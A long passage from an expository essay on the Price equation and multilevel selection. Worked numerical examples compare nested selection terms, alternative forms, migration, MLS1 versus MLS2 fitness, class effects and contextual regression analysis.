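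**w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′) + w̄E(Δz)**

Frank derived this form in the 1990s, and the philosopher Samir Okasha argued for it in a 2006 book. Okasha reasoned that fitness appears in both terms of the standard equation, so the covariance cannot contain the whole effect of selection. In the alternative form, fitness differences affect only the first term.

In Godfrey-Smith's six individuals, the change of form cuts the selection term from +0.5 to +0.143. The difference is much smaller in the 16-individual example, where we can use the alternative form at every level:

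| Term (times w̄) | Standard form | Alternative form |
|---|---|---|
| Among supergroups | −0.0188 | −0.0169 |
| Among groups | +0.0500 | +0.0497 |
| Within groups | −0.0625 | −0.0641 |
| Total | −0.0313 | −0.0313 |

The lowest line of the alternative form uses the plain average of the changes inside the four groups. This average gave the wrong answer in the standard expansion, but it is correct here because the covariances in the lines above already include the effect of unequal success.

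Godfrey-Smith objects that Okasha's form only moves the overlap. It removes fitness from the transmission term but brings inheritance into the selection term, because z′ depends on how offspring differ from their parents. Birch reports that Ken Waters independently made a similar argument in 2011. Birch calls the overlap "spill-over", and it occurs in both two-term forms.

The alternative form can mislead. Suppose two supergroups both start with a cooperator share of 0.5. One has a fitness of 1.5 and its share rises to 0.6, while the other has a fitness of 0.5 and its share falls to 0.4. The population's share then rises from 0.5 to 0.55. In the standard form, selection among supergroups is zero because they started with the same share, so the whole +0.05 is transmission. In the alternative form, the whole +0.05 is selection and transmission is zero.

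Godfrey-Smith uses a case like this, with individuals in place of supergroups, against Okasha's claim that the real requirement for evolution by natural selection is a nonzero Cov(w, z′). If the parents all have the same trait, that trait cannot explain why some have more offspring. The successful ones may have been lucky, or some other trait may have helped them.

Frank gives a different counterexample, in which healthy parents transmit a trait without bias and very sick individuals would transmit it with a large bias but never reproduce. The unweighted average E(Δz) includes the sick individuals, so it is far from zero even though no biased transmission occurs. Weighting by fitness removes them because they have zero fitness, so E(wΔz) is zero. Frank considers both forms useful and sees no reason to commit to one in advance.

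Okasha and Jun Otsuka later approached the question by working out what would have happened without each process. They found that removing transmission bias changes the outcome by the standard transmission term, and removing fitness differences changes it by the alternative selection term. Both terms include the interaction, so adding them counts it twice.

We can check this on the supergroups. If they had all grown equally while their cooperator shares changed as before, the population's cooperator share would have been 0.3625. It was actually 0.348, so selection among supergroups lowered it by 0.0147. If the supergroups had grown unequally but kept their cooperator shares, the population's share would have been 0.359, so the changes inside them lowered it by 0.0109. The two effects add up to 0.0255, but the actual fall was 0.0272. The gap of 0.0016 is the interaction divided by w̄. Okasha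 and Otsuka compare this to a two-way analysis of variance, in which two factors' separate effects add up to the total only if the factors do not interact.

The interaction is expected to be small in many ordinary cases, because mutation and sampling error are usually unrelated to fitness. It may be larger for groups, because a group's fitness and its transmission bias both depend on the fitnesses of the same members, so there is no general reason for them to be unrelated.

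Separating the interaction also requires a value of Δz for units without descendants. In the earlier example of four individuals with imperfect copying, the interaction is −0.025 if the childless individual's Δz is zero, as Price stipulated, and −0.008 if it is the average of the other three individuals' values. Okasha and Otsuka prefer to use the bias the individual would have had if it had reproduced, which nobody can observe. The same problem arises whenever a group dies out.

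A three-term version writes Cov(w, z), Cov(w, Δz) and w̄E(Δz) separately, so the interaction term, Cov(w, Δz), is not assigned to either selection or transmission. Birch prefers it for that reason, and gives a case where the interaction has a clear biological meaning. If a new mutation makes offspring help their parents raise more young, parents whose offspring carry it have a positive Δz for helping and have more offspring as a result.

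Even with three terms, the equation does not always isolate the effect of selection. Geneticists often replace the trait with a *breeding value*, which adds up the average effects of an individual's genes on the trait. A gene's average effect can depend on which other genes are common. When selection makes some genes more common, the breeding value of an unchanged set of genes can shift, and part of that shift is counted in w̄E(Δz). Birch calls this a tertiary effect of natural selection.

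The standard form seems the better default for a nested analysis because it needs no invented values for extinct groups and its transmission term is the one the next substitution expands. But when the interaction is large, researchers should report it separately, since readers could otherwise mistake it for a purely internal change.

### Regrouping and migration

These calculations all follow descendants by ancestry, wherever they now live. Frank (2011) notes that the theory allows descendants to form groups in any way, or not at all. So the standard expansion still works when everyone scatters and regroups each generation, as in Hamilton's model.

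A field worker who returns to the same two places usually counts residents instead. With ten copies of each individual and perfect copying, supergroup A's 80 members leave 80 offspring, including 38 cooperators, and B's 80 members leave 104, including 26 cooperators. Then 24 defectors born in B move to A.

| | Counted by ancestry | Counted by residence |
|---|---|---|
| Supergroup A | 80, of which 47.5% cooperate | 104, of which 36.5% cooperate |
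| Supergroup B | 104, of which 25% cooperate | 80, of which 32.5% cooperate |
| Among supergroups | −0.01875 | +0.01875 |
| Transmission term | −0.0125 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.03125 | −0.03125 |

Migration has no effect on the population's total, but it reverses the apparent fitnesses of the two supergroups, and the selection term changes sign. The Price equation holds for both columns because each assigns every later individual to exactly one earlier supergroup, but only the ancestry column measures reproductive success.

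The residence count also can't be expanded any further in the usual way. The next step would rewrite A's change as selection and transmission among A's groups, but 24 of A's residents have no parents in those groups. Their movement needs terms of its own:

wΔz for residents = wΔz for descendants + a(zₐ − z) − d(z_d − z)

Here a and d are the numbers of arrivals and departures per original member, and zₐ and z_d are the migrants' average traits. For supergroup A this gives −0.025 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.175. For B it gives 0 − 0.3 × (0 − 0.25) = +0.075. Their average is the −0.05 in the table.

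Immigration and emigration need to be measured separately because, according to *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration*, there is no single natural relation between them. They may rise and fall together, move in opposite directions or be independent.

Immigration from outside the whole population is a bigger problem, because the newcomers have no ancestor in the earlier population. An ecologist who only tracks population size can add separate terms for immigration and emigration. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* restricts its analysis to closed populations, explaining that such terms are harder to add to the Price equation because it relies on links between ancestors and descendants.

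Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, allow any pattern of links between the two populations. An individual in the later population may have one ancestor, several or none, and the ordinary Price equation is a special case. Frank gives a simpler version for newcomers only. If they make up a fraction p of the later population and have an average trait z*, then

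Δz̄ = (1 − p)[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)]/w̄ + p(z* − z̄)

Suppose 16 cooperators from elsewhere join the 184 descendants. They make up 8% of the new population, so the change in the cooperator share is 0.92 × (−0.0272) + 0.08 × (1 − 0.375) = +0.025. The share rises from 0.375 to 0.4, although selection within the original population lowers it.

Groups can also merge, or draw their founders from several older groups, so that the new group has no single ancestor. Borgstede, in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, replaces yes-or-no ancestry with weights between 0 and 1. Each parent of a mammal might have a weight of 0.5, while for learned behaviour the weights could measure how strongly each person influenced another. An individual can also belong partly to the earlier population and partly to the later one, as when people influence each other.

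Borgstede's equation has two terms. The first is the covariance between fitness and trait, where a unit's fitness is the average weight of its links to the later population. The second is the average of whatever the weighted sources fail to predict. Applied to groups, the method could give a merged group two partial ancestors. But the analyst has to choose the weights, and Borgstede concedes that influence will often be hard to measure. The equation also does not yet connect different selection processes acting on the same population, such as imitation and individual learning, and a nested analysis would need those connections.

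### Levels that turn over at different speeds

The Price equation holds over any interval, but the interval affects the size of its terms. A supergroup may last for many generations of its groups, and a group for many generations of its members. If an analysis follows one round of selection among supergroups, the transmission term includes many rounds of selection at the lower levels.

In supergroup A alone, a defector's fitness is 0.6 plus 1.2 times the cooperator share of its group, and a cooperator's is 0.4 lower. Over one generation, selection among the two groups is +0.05 and the transmission term is −0.075. If the same rule operates for five generations with the groups kept separate, comparing only the start with the end gives +0.162 for selection among groups and −0.326 for the transmission term. Selection among groups has roughly tripled, but the transmission term has more than quadrupled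 in magnitude. The cooperator share drops from 0.5 to 0.294 over the five generations.

Frank's 2011 paper measures this balance with the ratio

**R = log(−ΔS/Δτ)**

where ΔS is the selection term at some level and Δτ is the transmission term at the same level. R applies only when the two have opposite signs. It is zero when they cancel, positive when selection at that level is stronger and negative when transmission is. With logarithms to base 10, R falls from −0.18 to −0.30 between one generation and five. For the two supergroups R does not exist, because both terms are negative.

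The idea comes from the biologist George Williams, who defined a gene as hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information changes by itself. Frank finds that a single value of R cannot show whether something meets that standard, because R changes as the population evolves. For example, selection against a harmful mutation might be 100,000 times stronger than the mutation rate, in organisms with one copy of each gene. R is 3 when 1% of the population carries the mutation, and it falls to zero as selection reduces that share to about one individual in 100,000.

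Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, includes the speed of turnover in a simple model of competition:

**w = (x/y)(1 − y)ˢ**

An individual's competitiveness is x, and the average in its group is y. The individual's share of what its group produces is x/y. The group produces less when its members put more effort into competing, so its productivity is 1 − y. How often groups compete with one another, relative to how often individuals compete within them, is s, which is an exponent because fitness multiplies over time.

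To find the level of competitiveness that selection favours, let r be the amount by which y rises when x rises by one unit. In a population of groups, r is also the share of the trait's variance that lies among groups. The slope of log w with respect to x is

1/x − r/y − rs/(1 − y)

At the optimum this slope is zero and everyone has the same trait value, z*. Setting x = y = z* gives (1 − r)/z* = rs/(1 − z*), and therefore

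**z* = (1 − r)/(1 − r + rs)**

If half of the variance lies among groups, r is 0.5. When groups compete as often as individuals do, s is 1 and competitiveness, z*, is 0.5. When groups compete a tenth as often, s is 0.1 and z* rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, while group productivity falls from 0.5 to 0.09. To bring z* back down to 0.5, the share of variance among groups would have to rise to 91%.

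For this fitness function, R equals log(z/(1 − z)) + log(r/(1 − r)) + log s. Making competition among groups ten times rarer lowers R by 1, whatever the current trait value.

Frank applies the 2025 model to a hypothetical lineage of horses, adapted from Williams. Small horses do better within each species, but species of large horses last longer. Species compete far less often than individual horses, so s is small, and size increases only if r is large enough to compensate. Frank acknowledges that this oversimplifies the evolution of size, but thinks it captures the two main forces.

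In the model, r and s are separate quantities, but slower turnover can also change how much variation arises inside groups. Frank's 2011 paper describes microbial colonies in patches that eventually disappear. Each colony starts from genetically identical cells and sends out migrants throughout its life. Cells that spend more energy taking up food outcompete their neighbours but make the colony grow less efficiently.

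Without mutation, the cells in a colony never differ, so selection cannot act among them. Longer-lived colonies then evolve lower uptake and higher efficiency. A longer colony life has the opposite effect when there is mutation, because mutants with higher uptake have more generations in which to spread and send out migrants. A higher mutation rate strengthens this effect.

However, more rounds inside a group do not always increase transmission bias. During a long infection, parasites may evolve to exploit their host so heavily that they kill it and die with it. Bruce Levin and James Bull called this short-sighted evolution. The most harmful forms add to the transmission bias among hosts if they often reach new hosts. If they rarely do, they leave almost no descendants in the wider parasite population, and milder forms start most new infections, however fast the harmful ones evolve.

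## What counts as a trait and as fitness at each level

The calculations so far have measured a group's fitness as the average number of offspring its members leave. This is *member-based group fitness*, or MLS1 (for "multilevel selection 1"). Counting the new groups that a group founds gives a different measure, called *offspring-group fitness*, or MLS2. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, traces the distinction to Damuth and Heisler, who in 1988 were trying to make sense of the different ways biologists thought about group selection and species selection. Okasha later used the distinction in an account of how single cells evolved into multicellular organisms.

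Traits raise a similar choice, because some properties of a group are not averages of anything its members have.

### Counting members or counting groups

In Okasha's illustration, one group's twelve offspring form four groups of three, and another group's twelve form three groups of four. The two groups are equally fit if we count offspring individuals, but the first is fitter if we count offspring groups.

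With three levels, we can count a group's success by the number of individuals or groups it produces, and a supergroup's success by the number of individuals, groups or supergroups it produces.

In the 16-individual example, now with ten copies of each individual and perfect copying, supergroup A's 80 members leave 80 offspring and B's 80 members leave 104. A's offspring could form four groups of 20 and split into two supergroups with equal shares of cooperators, while B's form four groups of 26 and stay together. B would then gain 24 members without founding a new supergroup.

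| Unit counted | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | Average cooperator share before | Average cooperator share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.375 | 0.348 |
| Groups | 2 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.3625 |
| Supergroups | 2 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.4 |

Each row tracks a different average, with equal weight given to every individual in the first, every group in the second and every supergroup in the third. Average cooperation fell across individuals but rose across supergroups. Selection among supergroups, divided by average fitness, is −0.016 in the first row, zero in the second and +0.042 in the third.

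The nested expansion must use the same fitness measure throughout, because its first substitution works only if wᵢ is the average fitness of the groups in supergroup i. If we take the top term from the count of supergroups and the two lower terms from the count of individuals, each divided by its own average fitness, the sum is 0.042 + 0.043 − 0.054 = +0.031. This matches neither the rise of 0.025 in the third row nor the fall of 0.027 in the first. Okasha's MLS2 analysis avoids this mismatch by using separate equations for the groups and for the members of each group, but then there is no single total to divide among levels.

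We can correct the sum by multiplying every covariance inside supergroup i by Yᵢ/wᵢ, where Yᵢ is the number of supergroups that descend from i. This factor is 2 for A and 0.77 for B. The three terms become 0.0625 + 0.0692 − 0.0942 = 0.0375, and dividing by 1.5, the average number of descendant supergroups, gives the correct +0.025. Each of A's offspring now counts 2.6 times as much as each of B's, because A has one descendant supergroup for every 40 offspring and B has one for every 104.

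Even this repair assumes that A's two new supergroups have the same composition. If one had 36 cooperators among 60 members and the other had 2 among 20, their cooperator shares would average 35% (60% and 10%), but 47.5% of A's offspring would be cooperators. The equation would need a separate term for the difference.

### Whether one measure contains the other

In Okasha's account, the early stages of a transition to multicellular life are a case of MLS1 and the last stage is a case of MLS2. A cluster's MLS1 and MLS2 fitnesses are equal when cells first form clusters, then merely proportional, and finally independent. Okasha insists that MLS1 and MLS2 are "causal processes which either do or do not occur".

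Bourrat argues that a group's fitness and its members' fitness are two descriptions of one process. A group consists only of its members, so its fitness must depend on theirs. He takes fitness to be long-run success, and holds that a group's long-run success cannot diverge from that of its members. So there must be a map from one fitness to the other, even if nobody knows what it is.

Suppose that a member's true long-run fitness is w + e, where w is the fitness we measured and e is the error. The group's true fitness is then W + ē, with ē the average error among its members. Bourrat puts this into the MLS2 equation. With all fitnesses scaled to a population average of 1, and perfect copying, the result is

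ΔZ̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)] + Cov(ē, Z) + E[Cov(e, z)]

The first two terms are the MLS1 equation, and the other two correct for the error. Bourrat's version has four correction terms because he multiplies each covariance within a group by the group's fitness. But he defines members' fitness relative to the whole population, so the covariance already includes that weight, and two terms are enough. His conclusion does not depend on which version is used.

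The algebra alone doesn't show that e is an error, however, because the difference between any two numbers can be labelled an error. In the example, e would on average be positive in supergroup A and negative in B. It is an error only if A's offspring have better long-run prospects than B's, so the argument depends on the premise that the map exists.

Okasha accepts that groups depend on their members, but he denies that selection among groups must come from selection among members. A colony might split because of how its cells are arranged, without any cell leaving more offspring. Bourrat replies that this cannot go on indefinitely, and illustrates what it would require with two types of group. One type always produces two offspring groups that together have three times as many members as the parent group. The other always produces three offspring groups that together have twice as many.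 The first type is always fitter if we count members, and the second if we count groups.

But groups of the second type shrink by a third each generation. A group that starts with 1,000 members has about one left after 17 generations and cannot divide again. By then, a group of the first type would have nearly a million members. The two fitnesses stay independent only if group size has no limits and does not affect how many new groups a group can found.

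Limits on size restrict how far the two measures can diverge. If groups always have between 1 and 1,000 members, a lineage's growth in members and its growth in groups can differ by a factor of at most 1,000. Over 100 generations, that is an average difference of at most about 7% per generation. If supergroups contain up to 100 such groups, growth in members and growth in supergroups can differ by a factor of at most 100,000, or about 12% per generation over the same period. These limits rule out very little over a single generation.

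Bourrat's premise therefore seems sound for long-run growth when sizes are limited. But the Price equation usually covers a much shorter interval, over which the two counts can differ as much as they do for A and B. Bourrat also allows that species may be an exception, since one species could split rarely and still accumulate more members than another. He suspects that species with few members die out more often, which would bring the two measures back into agreement, but he leaves this as an empirical question.

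Gardner reaches a similar conclusion using *reproductive value*, the expected long-run genetic contribution of an individual or group to future generations. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' values, so adding up offspring individuals or offspring groups gives the same answer. In Okasha's illustration, simply counting groups would be correct if population regulation were so strong that a group of three produced as much as a group of four, while counting individuals would be correct if group size made no difference to an individual's prospects.

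Bourrat treats the choice between MLS1 and MLS2 as practical. MLS1 keeps more detail because it separates selection within groups from biased copying, while MLS2 combines them in one transmission term. But counting groups may be the only workable method when the map is too complicated to measure. In slime moulds, for example, the same cell may leave many descendants or none, depending on whether it ends up in the fruiting body or the stalk.

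In *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* (2021), Bourrat proposes replacing the old distinction with one between MLS1*, in which groups multiply only as a by-product of their members' multiplication, and MLS2*, in which groups have their own mechanisms for producing new groups. On this view, supergroup A's split would count as MLS2* only if something about A's organisation produced it, however many daughters A had.

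### Traits that only a group can have

If cooperators are scored 1 and other members 0, a group's share of cooperators is the average of its members' scores. Division of labour, whether among cells or among the agents in an AI team, can't be calculated this way because it is a trait only the group has. Each member just does one job or another.

Suppose every member of a group is either a forager or a guard, and let p be the share of foragers. We can measure division of labour by D = 4p(1 − p), which is 1 if the group is evenly split and 0 if everyone does the same job. A group starts with p = 0.5. Foragers leave 1.5 offspring each, guards leave 0.5, and all offspring do their parent's job. The share of foragers rises to 0.75, and D falls from 1 to 0.75.

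Unequal success among the members caused the whole fall of 0.25, but the nested expansion cannot express it as selection within the group, because members have no D of their own. Each member could be assigned the D of its group. Okasha similarly points out that each member has the property of living in a group with a particular sex ratio. The covariance within the group would then be zero whatever the members' fitnesses, because they would all have the same value, so the fall would still be in the transmission term.

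This difficulty does not arise above the group. A supergroup's value can be the average D of its groups, which gives one selection term for supergroups and another for groups within them. The expansion then stops at groups. With Frank and Godsoe's generalized equation, one could attribute the fall in D to changing frequencies, but the equation's lower terms depend on how one expands it.

Another option is to follow a different trait. Bourrat suggests that one could in principle replace a group trait such as density with the set of member traits that jointly determine it, and apply the multilevel equation to the whole set. Gardner would follow the breeding value, which is a genetic score. Breeders give a bull a breeding value for milk yield, although he produces no milk, because he passes on genes that affect his daughters' yield. Each member of a group can likewise have a breeding value for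 division of labour, and these values can be averaged at every level.

The equation then describes the change in the average score, which may differ from the change in division of labour itself. The biologist Charles Goodnight objected to using breeding values because they can shift from one generation to the next. Gardner's reply, *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, leaves such shifts in the transmission term to isolate the effect of natural selection. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it doesn't help explain why groups have become less specialised.

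A trait can also be an average and still depend on interactions. A cage's egg yield per hen is the average of its hens' yields, so we can assign the trait to individual hens. But aggressive hens may monopolise the food, and each hen might lay a different number of eggs if she lived alone. Bourrat calls such a trait "non-aggregative", because measuring the members in isolation would not give the group's value. The nested expansion still works for such traits, since it needs only the values that members have inside the group.

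### Categories instead of numbers

Some traits, such as colour or occupation, have no natural numerical values. If we number three colours 0, 1 and 2, the change in the average depends on which colour got which number. In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann (2025) derives a version of the equation that follows the whole distribution of types.

Each individual gets a list with a 1 in the place for its own type and 0 everywhere else. With three colours, red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). The average of these lists is the distribution of colours in the population. If p is a unit's share of the population, z its list, and a dash marks the later values, then

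ΔZ = Σ(p′ − p)z + Σp′(z′ − z)

The first sum is selection and the second is transmission. In Mann's example, a shop has equal numbers of red, green and blue balls, and a child picks only the red ones. Selection changes the frequencies of red, green and blue by (+2/3, −1/3, −1/3). If half of the chosen balls then turn green, transmission changes them by (−1/2, +1/2, 0), and the total change is (+1/6, +1/6, −1/3).

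Mann splits the selection term into between-group and within-group parts, and the same step works for any number of levels. To show this with three levels, we can relabel the four defectors in group B2 of the 16-individual example as loners and keep their fitness at 1.1. The table multiplies each change by w̄ = 1.15 to match the earlier figures.

| Selection | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
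| Among supergroups | −0.01875 | −0.01875 | +0.0375 |
| Among groups | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Within groups | −0.0625 | +0.0625 | 0 |
| Total | −0.03125 | +0.04375 | −0.0125 |

Every row sums to zero because one type's share of the population can grow only if the share of others shrinks. The cooperator column is the same as before, and the other columns separate two changes that the original example combined. Loners gain from selection among supergroups but lose more from selection among groups, while defectors gain only inside mixed groups.

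Mann concedes that three ordinary Price equations, one for each type, would give the same numbers. He prefers the list because it treats colour as one trait and builds in the rule that an individual has only one type. The categorical form also does not use covariance, which many people regard as Price's main insight.

Lists of types don't remove the difficulty with division of labour. A supergroup with equal numbers of foragers and guards may consist of two mixed groups, or of one group of foragers and one of guards. Its distribution of types is the same in both cases, but only the mixed groups divide their labour. We could classify the groups as "mixed" or "uniform", but the expansion would then stop at groups. Mann notes the same limit at the lowest level of his example, where it makes little sense to describe a red ball as a distribution of coloured ball-parts.

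His framework also cannot count offspring groups separately. Like Price, it puts all of a unit's descendants into one "package", so every group has exactly one descendant package, which can only be larger or smaller. Offspring-group fitness therefore reduces to member-based fitness.

### Members of different classes

So far, any difference in fitness between members of a group could count towards selection, including the difference between queens and workers. Queens leave more offspring because they are queens, so a gene that has no effect covaries with fitness and spreads if it happens to be more common among them. Gardner calls this a class effect and argues that we should not mistake it for natural selection.

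His remedy is to sort individuals into classes, such as sexes, ages or castes, and calculate the covariances separately for each class. Class k then gets a weight cₖ, its share of the population's reproductive value. With two levels, natural selection becomes

Σ cₖ Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + Σ cₖ E[Cov(w, z) within groups, class k only]

Here Wₖ and Zₖ are the average fitness and average genetic score of the class-k members of a group, and w is an individual's fitness relative to its class average. The first sum is supposed to measure selection among groups, but each of its covariances compares only members of the same class across groups, so none compares whole groups.

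Gardner's example is a parasitic wasp that lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the siblings compete for food. Some numbers for a similar species, in which each sex has half of the reproductive value, show what goes wrong:

| Brood | Brother's score (relative fitness) | Sister's score (relative fitness) | Brood average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (1.5) | 0 (0.5) | 0.5 (1.0) |
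| Second | 0 (0.5) | 1 (1.5) | 0.5 (1.0) |

The broods have identical averages, so the ordinary two-level equation gives zero selection among broods and +0.25 within them. But relative fitness compares a brother with other males and his sister with other females. Gardner's equation therefore gives a covariance of 0.25 among males and 0.25 among females, and zero within each one-member subgroup. The total is still +0.25, but all of it is among subgroups in different broods.

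Gardner identifies three situations in which whole groups can still be units of selection:

- All members of a group belong to the same class, although classes may differ from group to group.
- The classes within each group have the same average genetic score, as they do in a group of clones.
- The classes within each group have the same relative fitness.

Extra levels add to the problem. With three levels and two classes, there are six selection terms instead of three, and supergroups can be units of selection only if a similar condition holds for them. Groups themselves may also fall into classes, for instance if young colonies have worse prospects than old ones.

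Gardner concludes that kin selection can occur without group selection, even in clearly separate family groups. In *Master Class*, a published conversation about theories of social evolution, Birch takes this to mean that kin selection theory is mathematically richer and handles classes better. One can reply that the terms of the class-by-class equation still sum to the total change and separate comparisons among groups from those within them. Only the single number for group selection is lost, and a researcher who reports one covariance per class may not need it.

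The weights themselves have caused a longer dispute, over cancer. Many biologists describe cancer as selection for fast-dividing cells within an organism, which selection among organisms opposes. Gardner argued in 2015 that the spread of a tumour is not selection "in the strict sense of the genetical theory", because the tumour's cells die with their host. He made an exception for transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting.

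Okasha objected that cancer researchers do study natural selection among the cell lineages in a tumour. He also applied the argument one level higher, noting that most species die out without leaving daughter species, yet selection clearly takes place among their members.

Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, replied by treating reproductive cells and other body cells as two classes, with weights 1 − ε and ε respectively. He wrote that selection within a tumour gives a real covariance, but ε is so close to zero that it adds almost nothing to natural selection in the whole population. Similarly, he said, selection within a doomed species adds almost nothing to the evolution of the larger group of species it belongs to. Okasha answered that he could not reconcile this with what Gardner had written in 2015.

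Okasha is right that the earlier wording was stronger. The later position is easier to defend, and it agrees with the nested equation, which weights selection inside a unit by that unit's contribution to the later population. That contribution depends on the time interval. Selection among tumour cells can account for most of the change in the tumour over a few months of one patient's life, but its weight is practically zero over many human generations.

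## Whether each term measures a cause acting at its level

Once we have chosen a trait and a measure of fitness, every term in the nested equation has a definite value. Many biologists read these values causally. They take a nonzero selection term to mean that selection is acting at that level, and the size of the term to be how much of the change it produced. Okasha and Otsuka think that Price and Hamilton both understood the two-level equation this way.

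### By-products of selection at lower levels

We can test the causal reading on a population whose causes we know. Keep the 16 individuals in their groups and supergroups, but give them new fitnesses:

w = 1 + 0.4z

Let the trait be running speed, with z = 1 for fast individuals and z = 0 for slow ones. A fast individual has a fitness of 1.4 and a slow one has 1.0, whatever company they keep. Groups and supergroups make no difference to anyone, so on the causal reading the two upper terms should be zero. In fact both are positive:

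| Level | Variance component | Selection term |
|---|---|---|
| Supergroups | 0.015625 | +0.00625 |
| Groups within supergroups | 0.0625 | +0.025 |
| Individuals within groups | 0.15625 | +0.0625 |
| Total | 0.234375 | +0.09375 |

Each term is 0.4 times its variance component. Supergroup A contains more fast individuals than B, so its average fitness is higher. Within each supergroup, the group with more fast individuals also has higher average fitness. A third of the total change therefore appears as selection at levels that have no effect on fitness.

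In his 2006 book, Okasha called such terms *cross-level by-products*. George Williams had made a similar point in 1966. A herd of fast deer may do better than a herd of slow deer, but only because each fast deer does well for itself. Williams called this a "fortuitous group benefit", as opposed to a group adaptation, which evolves because it benefits the group. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, a review of Okasha's book, Kaplan describes a population in which only an individual's height affects its fitness. Tall groups have higher average fitness, but belonging to one doesn't make an individual fitter.

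*Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) discusses an extreme version from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If height does not vary within groups, the Price equation puts the whole change at the group level.

We could keep the causal reading by defining selection as any covariance between trait and fitness. Sober called this "selection of" a trait and used "selection for" a trait only when the trait causes the difference in fitness. Okasha and Otsuka advise against the broader definition for populations with several levels, because it would erase Williams' distinction.

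Another response is to restrict what counts as a group. Shelton and Michod call sets that an investigator has drawn arbitrarily *pseudo-groups*. Such sets can still produce a covariance among groups. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed counting only groups whose members affect one another's fitness. This removes the by-products in the running example, since nobody there affects anyone else. But if a group's average speed also raised its members' fitness slightly, with a slope of 0.001, the term among groups would rise only from 0.025 to 0.02506, yet this rule would count all of it as group selection instead of none. *Some Criticism of the Contextual Approach, and a Few Proposals* argues that Sober and Wilson's proposal gives wrong answers in a whole family of cases.

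### Contextual analysis with three levels

*Contextual analysis* tries to remove by-products by estimating each influence on fitness separately. Social scientists developed the method, and Heisler and Damuth brought it to multilevel selection in 1987. It is a multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant. With two levels, the variables are an individual's own trait and the average trait of its group. A third level adds the supergroup's average:

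wᵢⱼₖ = a + b₁zᵢⱼₖ + b₂zᵢⱼ + b₃zᵢ

In *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, Frank (1997) put regressions of this kind into the Price equation and allowed any predictor of fitness, including maternal effects and cultural beliefs.

For the original 16 cooperators and defectors, the regression fits perfectly:

**w = 1.6 − 0.4z + 1.2(group average) − 2(supergroup average)**

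The −0.4 is the fitness an individual loses by cooperating, and the 1.2 is the benefit of 0.3 from each cooperator times the four members of a group. The −2 comes from the supergroups' starting fitnesses. A starts 0.5 lower than B and has a cooperator share 0.25 higher, and −0.5 divided by 0.25 is −2.

To get from these coefficients to selection, we take the covariance of each part of the equation with the trait. The covariance between an individual's trait and its group's average is simply the variance of the group averages, and the same holds for supergroups. So

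Cov(w, z) = b₁Var(zᵢⱼₖ) + b₂Var(zᵢⱼ) + b₃Var(zᵢ)

where each variance runs over the whole population. The three variances are 0.234375, 0.078125 and 0.015625. Contextual analysis attributes the first part to individuals, the second to groups and the third to supergroups:

| Level | Price partition | Contextual analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Supergroup | −0.01875 | −0.03125 |
| Group | +0.05 | +0.09375 |
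| Individual | −0.0625 | −0.09375 |
| Total | −0.03125 | −0.03125 |

The two methods agree on the total and on the signs, but the contextual figure for groups is almost twice the Price figure. They disagree more seriously in the running example. Because b₂ and b₃ are zero there, contextual analysis correctly assigns the whole +0.09375 to the individual level.

### How the two partitions are related

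A short derivation connects the columns. Members of one group share the same group and supergroup averages, so fitness differs among them only through b₁. Next, average the regression equation over a group. The individual traits average to zᵢⱼ, which gives

wᵢⱼ = a + (b₁ + b₂)zᵢⱼ + b₃zᵢ

Among groups in the same supergroup, the slope of fitness against trait is therefore b₁ + b₂. Averaging again over a supergroup gives

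wᵢ = a + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)zᵢ

A Price term is a slope multiplied by a variance component. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the components for individuals, groups and supergroups, then

- Within groups: b₁V₁
- Among groups: (b₁ + b₂)V₂
- Among supergroups: (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)V₃

Each Price term equals the variance component at its level times the sum of the regression coefficients for that level and all lower levels. This holds for any number of levels. It also holds when the regression fits badly, because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every predictor and so add nothing to any term. Thies and Watson (2021) give the two-level version in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*.

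We can now break every Price term into its sources:

| Price term | From own trait | From group average | From supergroup average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among supergroups | −0.00625 | +0.01875 | −0.03125 | −0.01875 |
| Among groups | −0.025 | +0.075 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Within groups | −0.0625 | 0 | 0 | −0.0625 |
| Sum | −0.09375 | +0.09375 | −0.03125 | −0.03125 |

The rows add up to the Price terms and the columns to the contextual ones. The lowest Price term has one source, the middle one has two and the top one has three. By-products of lower-level effects can reverse a Price term's sign. If the supergroup coefficient were −0.5 instead of −2, a high supergroup average would still lower everyone's fitness, but the top Price term would be positive, at 0.3 × 0.015625, or about +0.005.

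A Price term can also be zero even when its level affects fitness. If each cooperator loses 0.4 units of fitness and adds 0.1 to the fitness of each of the four members of its group, then b₁ is −0.4 and b₂ is +0.4. The term among groups is zero because these two effects cancel. Okasha and Otsuka also raise this possibility.

Researchers in education and psychology use three-level regressions of this kind to study pupils in classes in schools. Kerkhoff and Nussbeck (2023), in *Estimation Quality and Required Sample Sizes in Three-Level Contextual Analysis Models*, write the equation with centred variables: the individual's difference from its group, the group's difference from its supergroup, and the supergroup's difference from the overall average. The coefficients are the slopes in the Price terms. For the 16 individuals, they are −0.4, +0.8 and −1.2, from the lowest level to the highest.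 Subtracting each slope from the one at the next level up recovers the contextual coefficients, +1.2 for groups and −2 for supergroups.

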